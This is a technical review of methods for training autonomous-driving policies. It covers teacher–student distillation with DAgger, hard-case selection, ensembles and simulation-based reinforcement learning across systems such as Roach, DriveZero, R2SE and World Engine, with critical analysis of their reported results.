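DAgger needs a teacher that can respond to any situation, so a reinforcement-learning agent can fill the role but a fixed sequence of actions from a fuzzing search can't. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods on a 3D racing game, where the teacher was a person supplying the steering, and on Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a near-optimal planner.

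### What robot arms learned from ten successes

The robot experiments by Jiang and colleagues show how copying successful runs can fail. Their set-up is similar to the one for driving. A general model controls the robot from camera images and written instructions. It handles most of a task well but fails in short phases that need precision, so the researchers trained a small reinforcement-learning specialist for each of these phases.

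In one task, two arms pick up a peg and a socket and fit them together. When the specialist took over for the critical phase, the robot succeeded every time. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the general model on ten specialist trajectories and let it do the whole task alone. It succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. The model had copied the specialist's jerky movements, and its errors also seem to have led it into situations that the ten trajectories did not cover.

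They then trained the model on the same recorded situations, but replaced the recorded actions with new ones generated by the specialist.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 60.0% |
| One new action per situation | 66.7% |
| Eight new actions, equal weights | 76.7% |
| Eight new actions, weighted by value estimate | 90.0% |
| Weighted actions, plus ten runs controlled by the model | 100% |

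The weight of each action was proportional to exp(*A*/0.1), where *A* is how many standard deviations its value estimate was above the average of the eight. An action one standard deviation above average got about 22,000 times the weight of an average one, so the model learned mostly from the action with the highest estimate.

In the last row, the model controlled the robot and the specialist only supplied actions to learn from, as in on-policy distillation. Training on 50 specialist runs instead also gave 100 per cent on this task. On a second task, clearing a table, 50 specialist runs gave 90 per cent, while ten specialist runs plus ten of the model's own gave 100 per cent. Each result comes from 30 trials, so the difference is only three trials, but the better result used 20 runs rather than 50.

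The value estimates also needed continued training. When Jiang and colleagues froze them while the model controlled the robot, performance gradually declined. Estimates learned from the specialist's own practice were apparently unreliable in the situations the model reached. Engineers who use value estimates to choose among a driving agent's actions could have the same problem.

### Roach and its camera student

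An early driving example is *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), by Zhang, Liniger and colleagues. They trained Roach, the expert that Lim and colleagues later compared PlanRL against. Roach is a single reinforcement-learning agent, not an ensemble. Its input is a top-down view of the road, the planned route, other road users and traffic lights, drawn from exact simulator data. Training took ten million steps in CARLA, or about a week on one machine.

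The student received its speed, simple route instructions and images from one wide-angle camera. Zhang and colleagues trained it with DAgger. They wanted an automated teacher partly because people find it hard to give the right action from sensor recordings when someone else is driving.

The table compares results for several things that the student could copy, after five rounds of DAgger, in a town and weather conditions that the student had not trained in. The success rate is the share of routes completed without colliding or getting stuck. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

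| Driver | Success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Student copying a rule-based expert's actions | 31% | 43% |
| Student copying Roach's actions | 57% | 66% |
| Student copying Roach's action probabilities | 74% | 79% |
| Student copying probabilities and internal features | 87% | 88% |
| Rule-based expert | 91% | 79% |
| Roach | 95% | 96% |

Copying probabilities worked considerably better than copying single actions here, though not on a second, more varied set of routes. The best student also learned to use camera images to reproduce Roach's *internal features*, the numbers that Roach's network calculates just before it chooses an action. That student had a slightly different network design, so not all of its gain came from the extra training signal.

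The weakest student scored low because it often stopped for reflections in puddles, which this version of CARLA drew incorrectly. Students that copied Roach got stuck much less often, so part of the improvement may be specific to this fault in the simulator.

Every student in the table trained with DAgger, so the table compares different choices of what to copy from the teacher. It doesn't show how much the students gained from driving during training.

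### DriveZero, whose student never drives in training

*DriveZero*, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, also has one teacher with exact data and a student that receives camera images. But its student trains only on recorded images and never drives in a simulator, so this isn't on-policy distillation. Training on recordings avoids the need to generate realistic camera images for every position the student might reach.

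The teacher learned by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic based on 922,703 recorded scenes. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. To create the student's training data, a program places the teacher in a recorded scene and lets it drive for 20 steps while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The student receives the camera images from the start of the scene and learns to output the teacher's path. Since the other road users don't react to the teacher, some of these paths may rely on gaps that real drivers would close.

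The student proposes 64 paths and minimises

min over *m* of the distance between path *m* and the teacher's path.

Training therefore corrects only the closest proposal. One proposal can learn to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, so the model does not learn a dangerous average of the two. A separate part of the network learns to score the proposals for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

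Xiaomi's researchers tested whether the teacher's paths were better for training than human ones. On a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes out of 100, a student trained on human paths scored 93.92, and one trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 when the researchers also gave the teacher different destinations in the same scenes and trained the student on the resulting paths.

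In this test, the teacher was useful mainly because it could show what to do in situations no human driver had recorded. The same should apply to hard cases, where human examples are scarce. But the differences are less than one point, and the researchers don't report how much scores vary between training runs. With a larger image network, the student scored 94.8, the same as human drivers, and adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised its score to 95.3.

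The researchers also compared their student with GigaPixel, which, unlike the student, was trained with DAgger in a simulator with simplified images. In a test where each model's actions affected what happened next, DriveZero without the simulated scenes averaged 39.4 points and GigaPixel 38.5. GigaPixel did better on the medium and hard routes, and DriveZero on the easy and extreme ones. The systems differ in many other ways, so these results are weak evidence on whether a student should drive during training.

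### Adding safety limits during distillation

A student can also have a feature its teacher lacks. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) used DAgger to add explicit safety limits to policies trained by self-play. The student keeps most of the teacher's network but replaces the final part with a *model predictive controller*. This program plans the next second of driving in ten steps, carries out the first step and plans again.

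The plan should stay within the road edges and outside an ellipse around each of the four nearest vehicles. Sometimes no plan satisfies all these limits, so the controller can break them, with a penalty for doing so. The controller is also *differentiable*, meaning the training program can calculate how a change in the network would alter the controller's output. The network can therefore learn what targets and priorities to give the controller.

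Training minimises the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's acceleration and steering commands, after scaling each command to its permitted range. At first the teacher drives all the vehicles in the simulator, and students gradually take over until they drive every one.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh used a small teacher and a large one, each a single policy. They trained every kind of student nine times from different random seeds to measure variation, not as an ensemble. The table gives the sum of the collision and off-road rates per vehicle. The "plain" students have an ordinary final layer instead of the controller. None of the policies had trained on the Waymo scenes.

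| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 24.5% | 18.1% | 29.8% |
| Its plain student | 22.6% | 20.5% | 29.9% |
| Its student with limits | 18.0% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Large teacher | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Its plain student | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Its student with limits | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

The large teacher's plain student did about as well as the teacher. Matching the teacher is easier here than with Roach, because the student receives the same kind of exact data as the teacher and doesn't have to interpret camera images. The limits helped when the teacher drove poorly or the scenes were unfamiliar, but they made little difference for the large teacher in CARLA.

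Distilling a student with limits from the large teacher took 2.0 to 3.3 hours, at most 30 per cent of the 11.4 hours needed to train the teacher. Distilling one from the small teacher took 2.8 to 4.7 hours, although that teacher had trained in only one hour. Distillation takes this long partly because the controller makes each training example take eight to ten times as long to process as with a plain student.

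General Motors (GM) claims a larger saving in training time. The company's director of AI research writes in *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) that 30 minutes of distillation can capture the equivalent of 12 hours of reinforcement learning. GM trains the teacher in a simplified simulator called Boxworld. During distillation, GM runs Boxworld in parallel with a simulator that produces realistic sensor data, so that the teacher can guide a student that receives this data.

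The figure comes from GM itself, and the post gives no test results, hardware details or definition of "equivalent". A ratio of 24 to 1 is plausible, given how much less demanding Hartmann and Naghizadeh's training would have been without the controller. But the ratio covers only the transfer of skills from the teacher, which GM still has to train first.

GM also adds an output to its models that estimates epistemic uncertainty. When the estimate is high, the system flags the situation for engineers to examine and add to the training data. Snyder describes this separately from distillation and doesn't mention an ensemble. The method resembles using disagreement within an ensemble to choose hard cases, except that a single model provides the estimate.

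### When the teacher has information the student lacks

The earlier example of a pedestrian hidden behind a van involves a *privileged-information gap* between teacher and student. This gap affects what the student learns even if training works perfectly. A student that minimises squared error learns, for each observation *o*, the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same:

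*a*(*o*) = sum over *s* of *P*(*s* | *o*) × *a*_T(*s*).

Suppose one parked van in 1,000 hides a pedestrian about to step out. The teacher brakes at 6 m/s² for that van and doesn't brake for the others. The student can't tell the vans apart, so it learns the average, 0.006 m/s², which has no practical effect. If engineers weight the hard cases so that vans hiding a pedestrian count for half of the training examples, the student learns to brake at 3 m/s² for every van. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities would brake at 6 m/s² for a random one in 1,000 vans, or for a random half of them if the hard cases were weighted this way.

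A careful driver would pass every such van slowly enough to stop. The teacher never demonstrates this, because it always has the pedestrian's position. DAgger doesn't solve this, because it collects more of the same contradictory examples.

The most direct remedy, as in the search for solutions, is to give the teacher only what the car's sensors would detect. If vans sometimes hide pedestrians during practice, the teacher earns more reward on average by slowing down near vans. But solutions become harder to find, and the simulator has to calculate what is visible at every step. The training cases must also include vans with nobody behind them, or the teacher will learn to crawl past every van. Xiaomi's researchers partly adopted this approach when they prepared the *DriveZero* teacher for real cars, mixing imperfect output from the cars' perception system into its training data. They report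 a demonstration in dense city traffic but no failure rates.

Engineers can also give the student more information. Several seconds of video might show a pedestrian walking behind the van, but video won't reveal someone who was hidden throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that copying Roach's internal features helped only when the student received enough information about the route. Those features partly encode the route, so a student without it could not reproduce them. This is only indirect evidence for the pedestrian case, because the student was missing route information rather than the position of a hidden person.

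A third option, used by ∞-Driver, is to discard examples that the student still reproduces badly after long training. This removes some contradictory actions, but it may remove hard cases that the student could have learned with more practice. It also leaves the student without an example of what to do near the van.

Finally, the student can continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, using only its own observations. It would then experience the consequences of passing vans too fast and could learn caution that the teacher never showed. Lu and colleagues combined copying with reward, which suggests that the two kinds of training can work together. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the simulator has to produce realistic camera images throughout a long process of trial and error.

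### Learning from several teachers

Roach, DriveZero and the policies of Hartmann and Naghizadeh each had one reinforcement-learning teacher. With an ensemble of teachers, engineers also have to decide which teacher's actions the student should copy.

If the student minimises its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from all the teachers, it learns the average of their probabilities. For example, if eight teachers are certain to brake and two are certain to swerve, the student learns to brake with 80 per cent probability and swerve with 20 per cent. If it draws a new action several times a second, it may start to swerve, then brake, and complete neither manoeuvre. It is probably safer to choose the teacher that does best in reruns of each case and keep that teacher for the whole rollout.

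During on-policy distillation, the student may reach situations the teacher has never experienced. A wide spread in the ensemble's value estimates could indicate these situations, and engineers could then leave out the teacher's action or test it in the simulator first. This use of the ensemble has not been tested in the driving systems described here.

An older study, *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2021), worked in the opposite direction. It trained an ensemble of five networks to imitate human demonstrations, then used the ensemble to guide a reinforcement-learning agent. The ensemble was the teacher, but it had learned from people instead of searching for solutions itself.

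In the more successful version, the agent lost reward for departing from the ensemble's predictions. Where the five networks disagreed, their combined prediction covered a wider range of actions, so the agent had more freedom to explore. Huang and colleagues compared this with guidance from a single network on three simulated tasks, which included the same left turn demonstrated in two different styles.

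| Task | Single network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, assertive style | 96% | 96% |
| Left turn, cautious style | 90% | 96% |
| Roundabout | 72% | 84% |

The figures are success rates over 50 test runs. The ensemble's largest advantage, at the roundabout, was six runs, which could be due to chance, but training on the cautious turn was also more stable with the ensemble. The agent gained more from its own practice. The cloned ensemble by itself succeeded in 72 per cent of assertive turns, 70 per cent of cautious turns and only 36 per cent of roundabout runs.

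## What complete systems achieve in rare situations

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents R2SE, which contains more of the process than any system described so far. R2SE selects hard cases, trains on them with reinforcement learning, and uses an ensemble's disagreement to decide which policy should drive. But it keeps the ensemble as a permanent part of the driving model instead of training a new student on the ensemble's demonstrations.

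### Scoring the difficulty of a case

R2SE starts with a *generalist*, a driving model trained to copy human drivers. A program runs the generalist on its own training clips and gives each clip the difficulty score

*F* = (1 − *S*) + 0.1*E* + 0.01*H*.

*S* is a planning score between 0 and 1, *E* is the error in detecting vehicles and road features, scaled so that the largest error is 1, and *H* represents the generalist's uncertainty about which path to take. To calculate *S*, the program simulates the planned path among replayed traffic and works out

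*S* = collision score × road score × (5 × time-to-collision score + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Hitting another moving vehicle or leaving the road makes *S* zero, which adds 1 to the difficulty. If the car drives safely and comfortably but makes only 80 per cent of the possible progress, *S* is 11/12, which adds about 0.08.

The printed formula for *H* omits the minus sign from *entropy*, the usual measure of uncertainty, which is −∑ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each path. If the generalist gives two paths equal probability, the entropy is 0.69 but the printed formula gives −0.69, so an uncertain choice would make the clip count as easier. The error would have little effect in practice. The generalist chooses among 8,192 paths, so the entropy can't exceed 9.01, and *H* can change the difficulty by at most 0.09.

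The printed selection rule has a more serious error. It keeps clips at or below the first percentile of difficulty, the easiest 1 per cent, whereas the text describes the hardest 1 per cent, or about 1,000 of roughly 100,000 clips. The software probably did select hard cases, because one reported experiment trained only on clips with a planning score of zero. The printed objective for training the generalist also has a reversed sign, so minimising it would push the model away from human driving.

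### Six adapters on one network

Retraining the whole generalist on hard cases could damage its ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues instead keep its parameters fixed and train *low-rank adapters*, small additions to some of its layers. If *W* is the table of parameters in one layer, adapter *k* changes it to

*W* + *A*ₖ*B*ₖ / *r*,

where *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ are two narrow tables and *r* is their width. With *r* set to 16, an adapter for a layer of 256 by 256 parameters has 8,192 parameters, an eighth as many as the layer itself. R2SE uses six adapters, which together have three-quarters as many parameters as the layer. The ensemble is therefore not much smaller than the part of the network it modifies, but engineers can recover the original generalist exactly by switching the adapters off.

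The paper assigns each adapter to a "task" but doesn't explain how the tasks differ. At test time, all six adapters process the same scene, and the program averages their outputs to form the *specialist*. In the version with 8,192 fixed paths, these outputs are probabilities, so averaging them can't create a dangerous path halfway between left and right.

The adapters learn by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method developed for language models. The planner proposes many paths for the same scene, and the simulator scores each one. Training makes the paths with above-average scores more likely. Suppose four paths score 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.425 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so their standardised rewards are about −1, −1, 0.9 and 1.1. The method needs no value estimates because it compares each path's score with the others in the group.

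Liu and colleagues add penalties meant to discourage unsafe, uncomfortable and slow driving. They also mix ordinary clips into the training data and continue to train the adapters to copy human drivers. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the simulator scores each path without producing new camera images. Training this way takes little computation, but the adapters never receive images from positions that only their own driving would reach.

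### Choosing between the specialist and the generalist

The program measures disagreement among the six adapters by *U*, the variance of their outputs. It first calculates *U* for the hard training cases and fits a *generalised Pareto distribution*, a curve often used to model extreme values, to the results. It then compares *U* in each new scene with that curve. According to the text, unusually high disagreement means the scene is outside the specialist's experience, so the generalist should drive.

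The printed rule does the opposite of what the text describes. It defines *P*(*U*) as the share of hard cases whose disagreement is no greater than *U*, and selects the generalist when *P*(*U*) is 0.75 or less. The specialist would therefore drive when its members disagreed most. The rule would match the text if *P*(*U*) were the share of hard cases with *more* disagreement, since a low value would then mean the scene was unusual. Without the software, it's impossible to tell which rule produced the results.

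The table shows how the score changed with the threshold on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The overall score is the average of *S*, multiplied by 100. The first and last rows come from tests without switching.

| Threshold | Scenes given to the generalist | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist only | 0% | 89.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 90.1 |
| 0.25 | 10.1% | 91.1 |
| 0.50 | 25.9% | 91.3 |
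| 0.75 | 50.0% | 91.6 |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.3 |
| Generalist only | 100% | 87.0 |

The middle column, which the paper calls the "expand rate", does not seem to count scenes given to the specialist. If the specialist had driven only 2.1 per cent of scenes, the overall score could not have exceeded 89.1, even if the specialist had raised each of those scenes from 0 to 100.

Switching between the policies by disagreement scored 91.6. Sending half the scenes to each policy at random would have scored about 88.4 on average, the midpoint of their individual scores of 87.0 and 89.7, so disagreement helped predict which policy would do better. The improvement may be slightly overstated because Liu and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test scenes, but every threshold they tried did better than either policy alone.

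They also compared ways of modelling the disagreement. A simple percentile rule scored 87.9, a log-normal curve 90.2 and the generalised Pareto distribution 91.6. They take this as evidence that the Pareto distribution describes extreme cases best. But the scenes fall in the same order of disagreement under every method, so changing the method mainly changes the level of disagreement at which control switches. A percentile rule with a better threshold might do just as well.

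### What R2SE gained

NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes are separate from the training clips but come from the same collection of recorded driving. For each scene, the planner receives one set of observations and outputs a path for the next four seconds. R2SE raised the generalist's score from 87.0 to 91.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. The next table shows how the score changed as Liu and colleagues added parts of the method.

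| Training | Collision score | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 98.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Imitation and penalties | 98.7 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Penalties and reward, no imitation | 99.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Imitation, penalties and reward | 98.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| All three, with switching | 99.0 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

The penalties added 2.3 points, the main reward another 0.4 and switching another 1.9. Without imitation, the planner avoided collisions slightly better but made less progress. The reward is the same planning score *S* that the benchmark uses, whereas the generalist was trained only to copy people. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to score well on the benchmark, and the car may not have improved as much by other measures.

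Training on about 500 clips with a planning score of zero was enough to reach 91.2. Training on the hardest 1 per cent of clips gave 91.6, the hardest 5 per cent 91.4 and the hardest 10 per cent 90.9. These differences are small, and the experiment had no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen clips, so it doesn't show how much selecting hard clips contributed.

The average score rose across the whole test set, so the gain on hard cases did not make driving worse overall. Scores still fell on some scenes, but Liu and colleagues report 41 per cent less of this forgetting than when they retrained the full planner by reinforcement learning.

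The improvement was smaller in Bench2Drive, where the car's actions affect what happens next. When Liu and colleagues applied R2SE to a different generalist, TF++, the success rate rose from 67.3 to 69.5 per cent, or about five more of the 220 routes. Success in emergency braking rose from 83.3 to 90 per cent, but success in merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 per cent. The training cases, like the test routes, came from CARLA scenarios, so the dangers in the test were probably of familiar kinds.

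R2SE had larger effects on weaker driving models, but not all of them were good. In a group of hard scenarios with aggressive drivers or accidents, a model called VAD completed 85 per cent of the route with R2SE, up from 58 per cent. But it also committed more infractions, and its driving score fell from 44.0 to 41.2. The driving score of another model, TCP, rose from 23.9 to 55.2 on the same scenarios.

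The highest score in the paper, 96.5 on NAVSIM, is above the human score. Liu and colleagues obtained it by using a scorer based on the benchmark's own measure to choose among the planner's proposals, so the result doesn't mean that the car drives better than a person.

### Rebuilding failures in a simulator

*World Engine* (2026) uses a single driving policy rather than an ensemble. It turns recorded failures into simulated worlds with camera images, which gives the policy more realistic practice than R2SE does.

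A program runs a driving model, trained to copy human drivers, through recorded scenes with replayed traffic and marks those in which the model crashes or leaves the road. In the main experiment, it found 5,340 such scenes among about 50,000. The researchers then rebuilt scenes using *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes. A program adjusts the position, size, colour and transparency of each shape until images generated from the shapes match the recorded ones. The method represents moving objects separately from the background, so engineers can move a car and generate the images that the cameras would have recorded.

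A diffusion model generates new movements for the other road users in two ways. The first shifts the destination of each nearby road user by up to a metre, producing a slightly different version of the same event. The second picks one of the road users nearest the car and gives it a destination close to the car's own, so that it is likely to cut in.

A program then smooths the paths and rejects scenes that start with an unavoidable collision or in which a vehicle leaves the road. These checks don't show that the car can avoid a collision later in the scene. STRIVE's search for an escape path would be a useful addition.

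Reinforcement learning trains the policy in the rebuilt scenes. Its reward has the same structure as R2SE's planning score, so a serious collision cancels any reward for progress or comfort. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the policy close to the original driving model, much as Cornelisse and colleagues kept theirs close to a clone of human drivers. Training uses both ordinary recordings and simulated runs, with priority given to moments when the policy fails, nearly fails or drives very differently from a person.

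### Which parts of World Engine helped

The researchers tested the policy on 288 failure-prone scenes from recordings held out from training. Each test lasted four seconds. The other vehicles could speed up or brake in response to traffic in their lane but couldn't swerve.

The ordinary-driving score in the table comes from recorded scenes in which the planner's actions don't affect what it observes next. The other columns come from the rare scenes, where the planner's actions do affect what it observes. A run counts as a success if the vehicle doesn't collide with anything or leave the road.

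| Training after imitation | Ordinary score | Rare success | Rare progress | Rare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| More imitation, rare recordings | 87.5 | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rare recordings | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, synthetic replays | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
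| Reinforcement learning, simulated driving | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Reinforcement learning on fixed recordings raised the score on rare situations by only 0.9 points compared with more imitation learning on the same kind of data, and it slightly lowered the success rate. Replacing ordinary recordings with rare ones added 2.6 points. The largest gain, 4.5 points, came from training the policy in the simulator, where its actions affected what happened next.

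Generated traffic added another 2.8 points and raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, but the car made less progress. The policy trained on synthetic replays, in which it could not affect the scene, was even more cautious. It succeeded in 87.2 per cent of the rare scenes, almost as many as the full system, but it made much less progress and its ordinary driving got worse.

These results also suggest caution about R2SE's NAVSIM score. R2SE trains its adapters on recorded hard cases in replayed traffic, and the policy in the fourth row was trained in much the same way. On rare recordings that planners could not affect, that policy scored 59.2 after the extra training, up from 47.1, but its success rate was no better once its actions affected the scene. R2SE likewise improved considerably on recorded scenes but only modestly in Bench2Drive.

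The full system raised the success rate on the rare scenes from 73.7 to 88.9 per cent, succeeding in about 44 more scenes. Because baseline models tend to fail on these scenes, almost any change to the model might have turned some failures into successes by chance. Chance probably does not explain most of the gain, however, because policies trained on ordinary or rare recordings performed poorly. The rare scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so they test the system on new examples of broadly familiar dangers.

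*World Engine* also compares the extra practice with collecting more human driving data. After practice, a model first trained on 50,000 scenes did better than one trained by imitation on 103,000. The paper extends the trend from smaller datasets to estimate that imitation alone would need roughly ten times as much data to match the model that practiced. That estimate is much less certain than the direct comparison because it lies far outside the tested range.

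### Tests on Huawei's driving system

The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which is used in more than a million vehicles. They first trained a model on about 80,000 hours of recorded driving, then trained it further on a mixture of one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. They tested the model in simulation on the computer hardware used in production cars, and on one test vehicle in Shanghai. The paper doesn't report that Huawei has installed this model in customers' cars.

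The table shows how much less often the further-trained model had each kind of failure in simulation.

| Test cases | Kind of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 15.8% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collision at a junction | 24.1% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Collision with the vehicle cutting in | 45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4% |
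| 10,986 ordinary cases | Collision with a moving object | 13.2% |
| 10,986 ordinary cases | Collision with a stationary object | 20.0% |

Ordinary driving improved too, which is encouraging for a method that concentrates on rare events. But the percentages don't show how many collisions there were. Falls from 11 collisions to 6 and from 110 to 60 are both reductions of 45.5 per cent, but the second would be much stronger evidence.

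The comparison also favours the further-trained model because it used more computation. The first model took 40,000 processor-hours to train, and the extra training took another 15,000. The researchers don't report giving the first model another 15,000 processor-hours on ordinary data, so longer training alone might account for some of the improvement.

On the road, the further-trained model completed about 200 kilometres in three runs without the safety driver having to intervene. The original model needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate as another car began to merge into its lane. The result is consistent with the simulations, but a difference of one intervention in 200 kilometres could easily be due to chance.

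*World Engine* also reports limits that are especially relevant to hard cases. The process can't find kinds of danger that never appear in the recordings. Its images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, which an emergency swerve may require. The generated pedestrians and cyclists are also less realistic than the generated cars.

The researchers want to repeat the process by finding and correcting the improved model's remaining failures. When they tried several rounds with the smaller research model (58.3 million parameters), its driving tended to become unstable. They suggest a larger model might be more stable, but they have tested only one round with Huawei's system.

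### What Waymo's earlier study separated

The 2022 study by Lu and colleagues is older and simpler, but it separates the effects of reinforcement learning and hard cases more clearly. Its strongest baseline was *model-based adversarial imitation*, in which a policy drives in a simulator and learns to make its overall pattern of driving resemble that of people. For the hardest 1 per cent of test segments, the table shows the share in which each policy crashed or left the road.

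| Training method | Trained on all segments | Trained on the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 7.28% | 4.21% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 3.72% | 2.59% |

Training on hard cases alone reduced failures by 42 per cent, adding reinforcement learning alone reduced them by 49 per cent, and doing both reduced them by 64 per cent, so each still helped when the other was present. The study's headline figure of over 38 per cent comes from the right-hand column, where both policies trained on hard cases. The reduction was 55 per cent compared with behaviour cloning on the same segments, which failed 5.79 per cent of the time.

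Across all test driving, the combined policy trained on hard cases failed in 2.81 per cent of segments and adversarial imitation in 2.45 per cent, a difference within the variation between training runs. However, the combined policy covered only 88 per cent of the human drivers' distance, compared with 97 per cent for adversarial imitation. The standard reward did not include progress. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car go much farther without a major loss of safety.

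Replayed traffic probably made the combined policy look worse than it was, because some real drivers would have braked. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from each of the two policies. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of the imitation policy's, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The test segments were separate from the training segments, but they came from the same San Francisco fleet, and the same classifier had chosen the hard ones.

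### What the ensemble itself contributes

None of these three papers isolates the benefit of an ensemble. *World Engine* and the policies in Waymo's study improved without one. R2SE has one, but Liu and colleagues always used six adapters and didn't compare them with a single adapter. They did vary the width of the adapters, the share of hard cases, the curve used to model disagreement and the switching threshold.

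The 1.9-point gain from switching is the closest measure of the ensemble's contribution, because the program bases its choice on the ensemble's disagreement. But the gain also depends on having the original generalist available. In addition, a single adapter could provide a different signal for switching, such as the entropy of its path probabilities. If that signal worked equally well, the other five adapters would be unnecessary.

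Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the ensemble. It limits the average error of the six specialists on new data to

average training error + √[(*D*(*Q*, *P*) + log(2√*n* / δ)) / 2*n*],

where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. *Q* gives each of the six trained networks a probability of one sixth, and *P* is a set of probabilities chosen before training. *D*(*Q*, *P*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

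If *P* covers a continuous range of possible networks, it gives zero probability to any single network. *D*(*Q*, *P*) is then infinite, so the formula sets no limit. Even a finite limit would apply to the members' average error, not to the error of their combined prediction, so it couldn't show that six adapters are better than one.

A fair test would compare R2SE's six adapters of width 16 with one adapter of width 96, which has the same number of parameters. Both versions would need the same hard cases, the same total number of simulated paths and the option of handing control to the generalist. The single adapter would hand over control based on its entropy, and the ensemble based on the disagreement among its adapters. Engineers would have to test both versions on new hard cases in reactive traffic and repeat the training several times, because a difference of one or two points could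 easily be due to chance.
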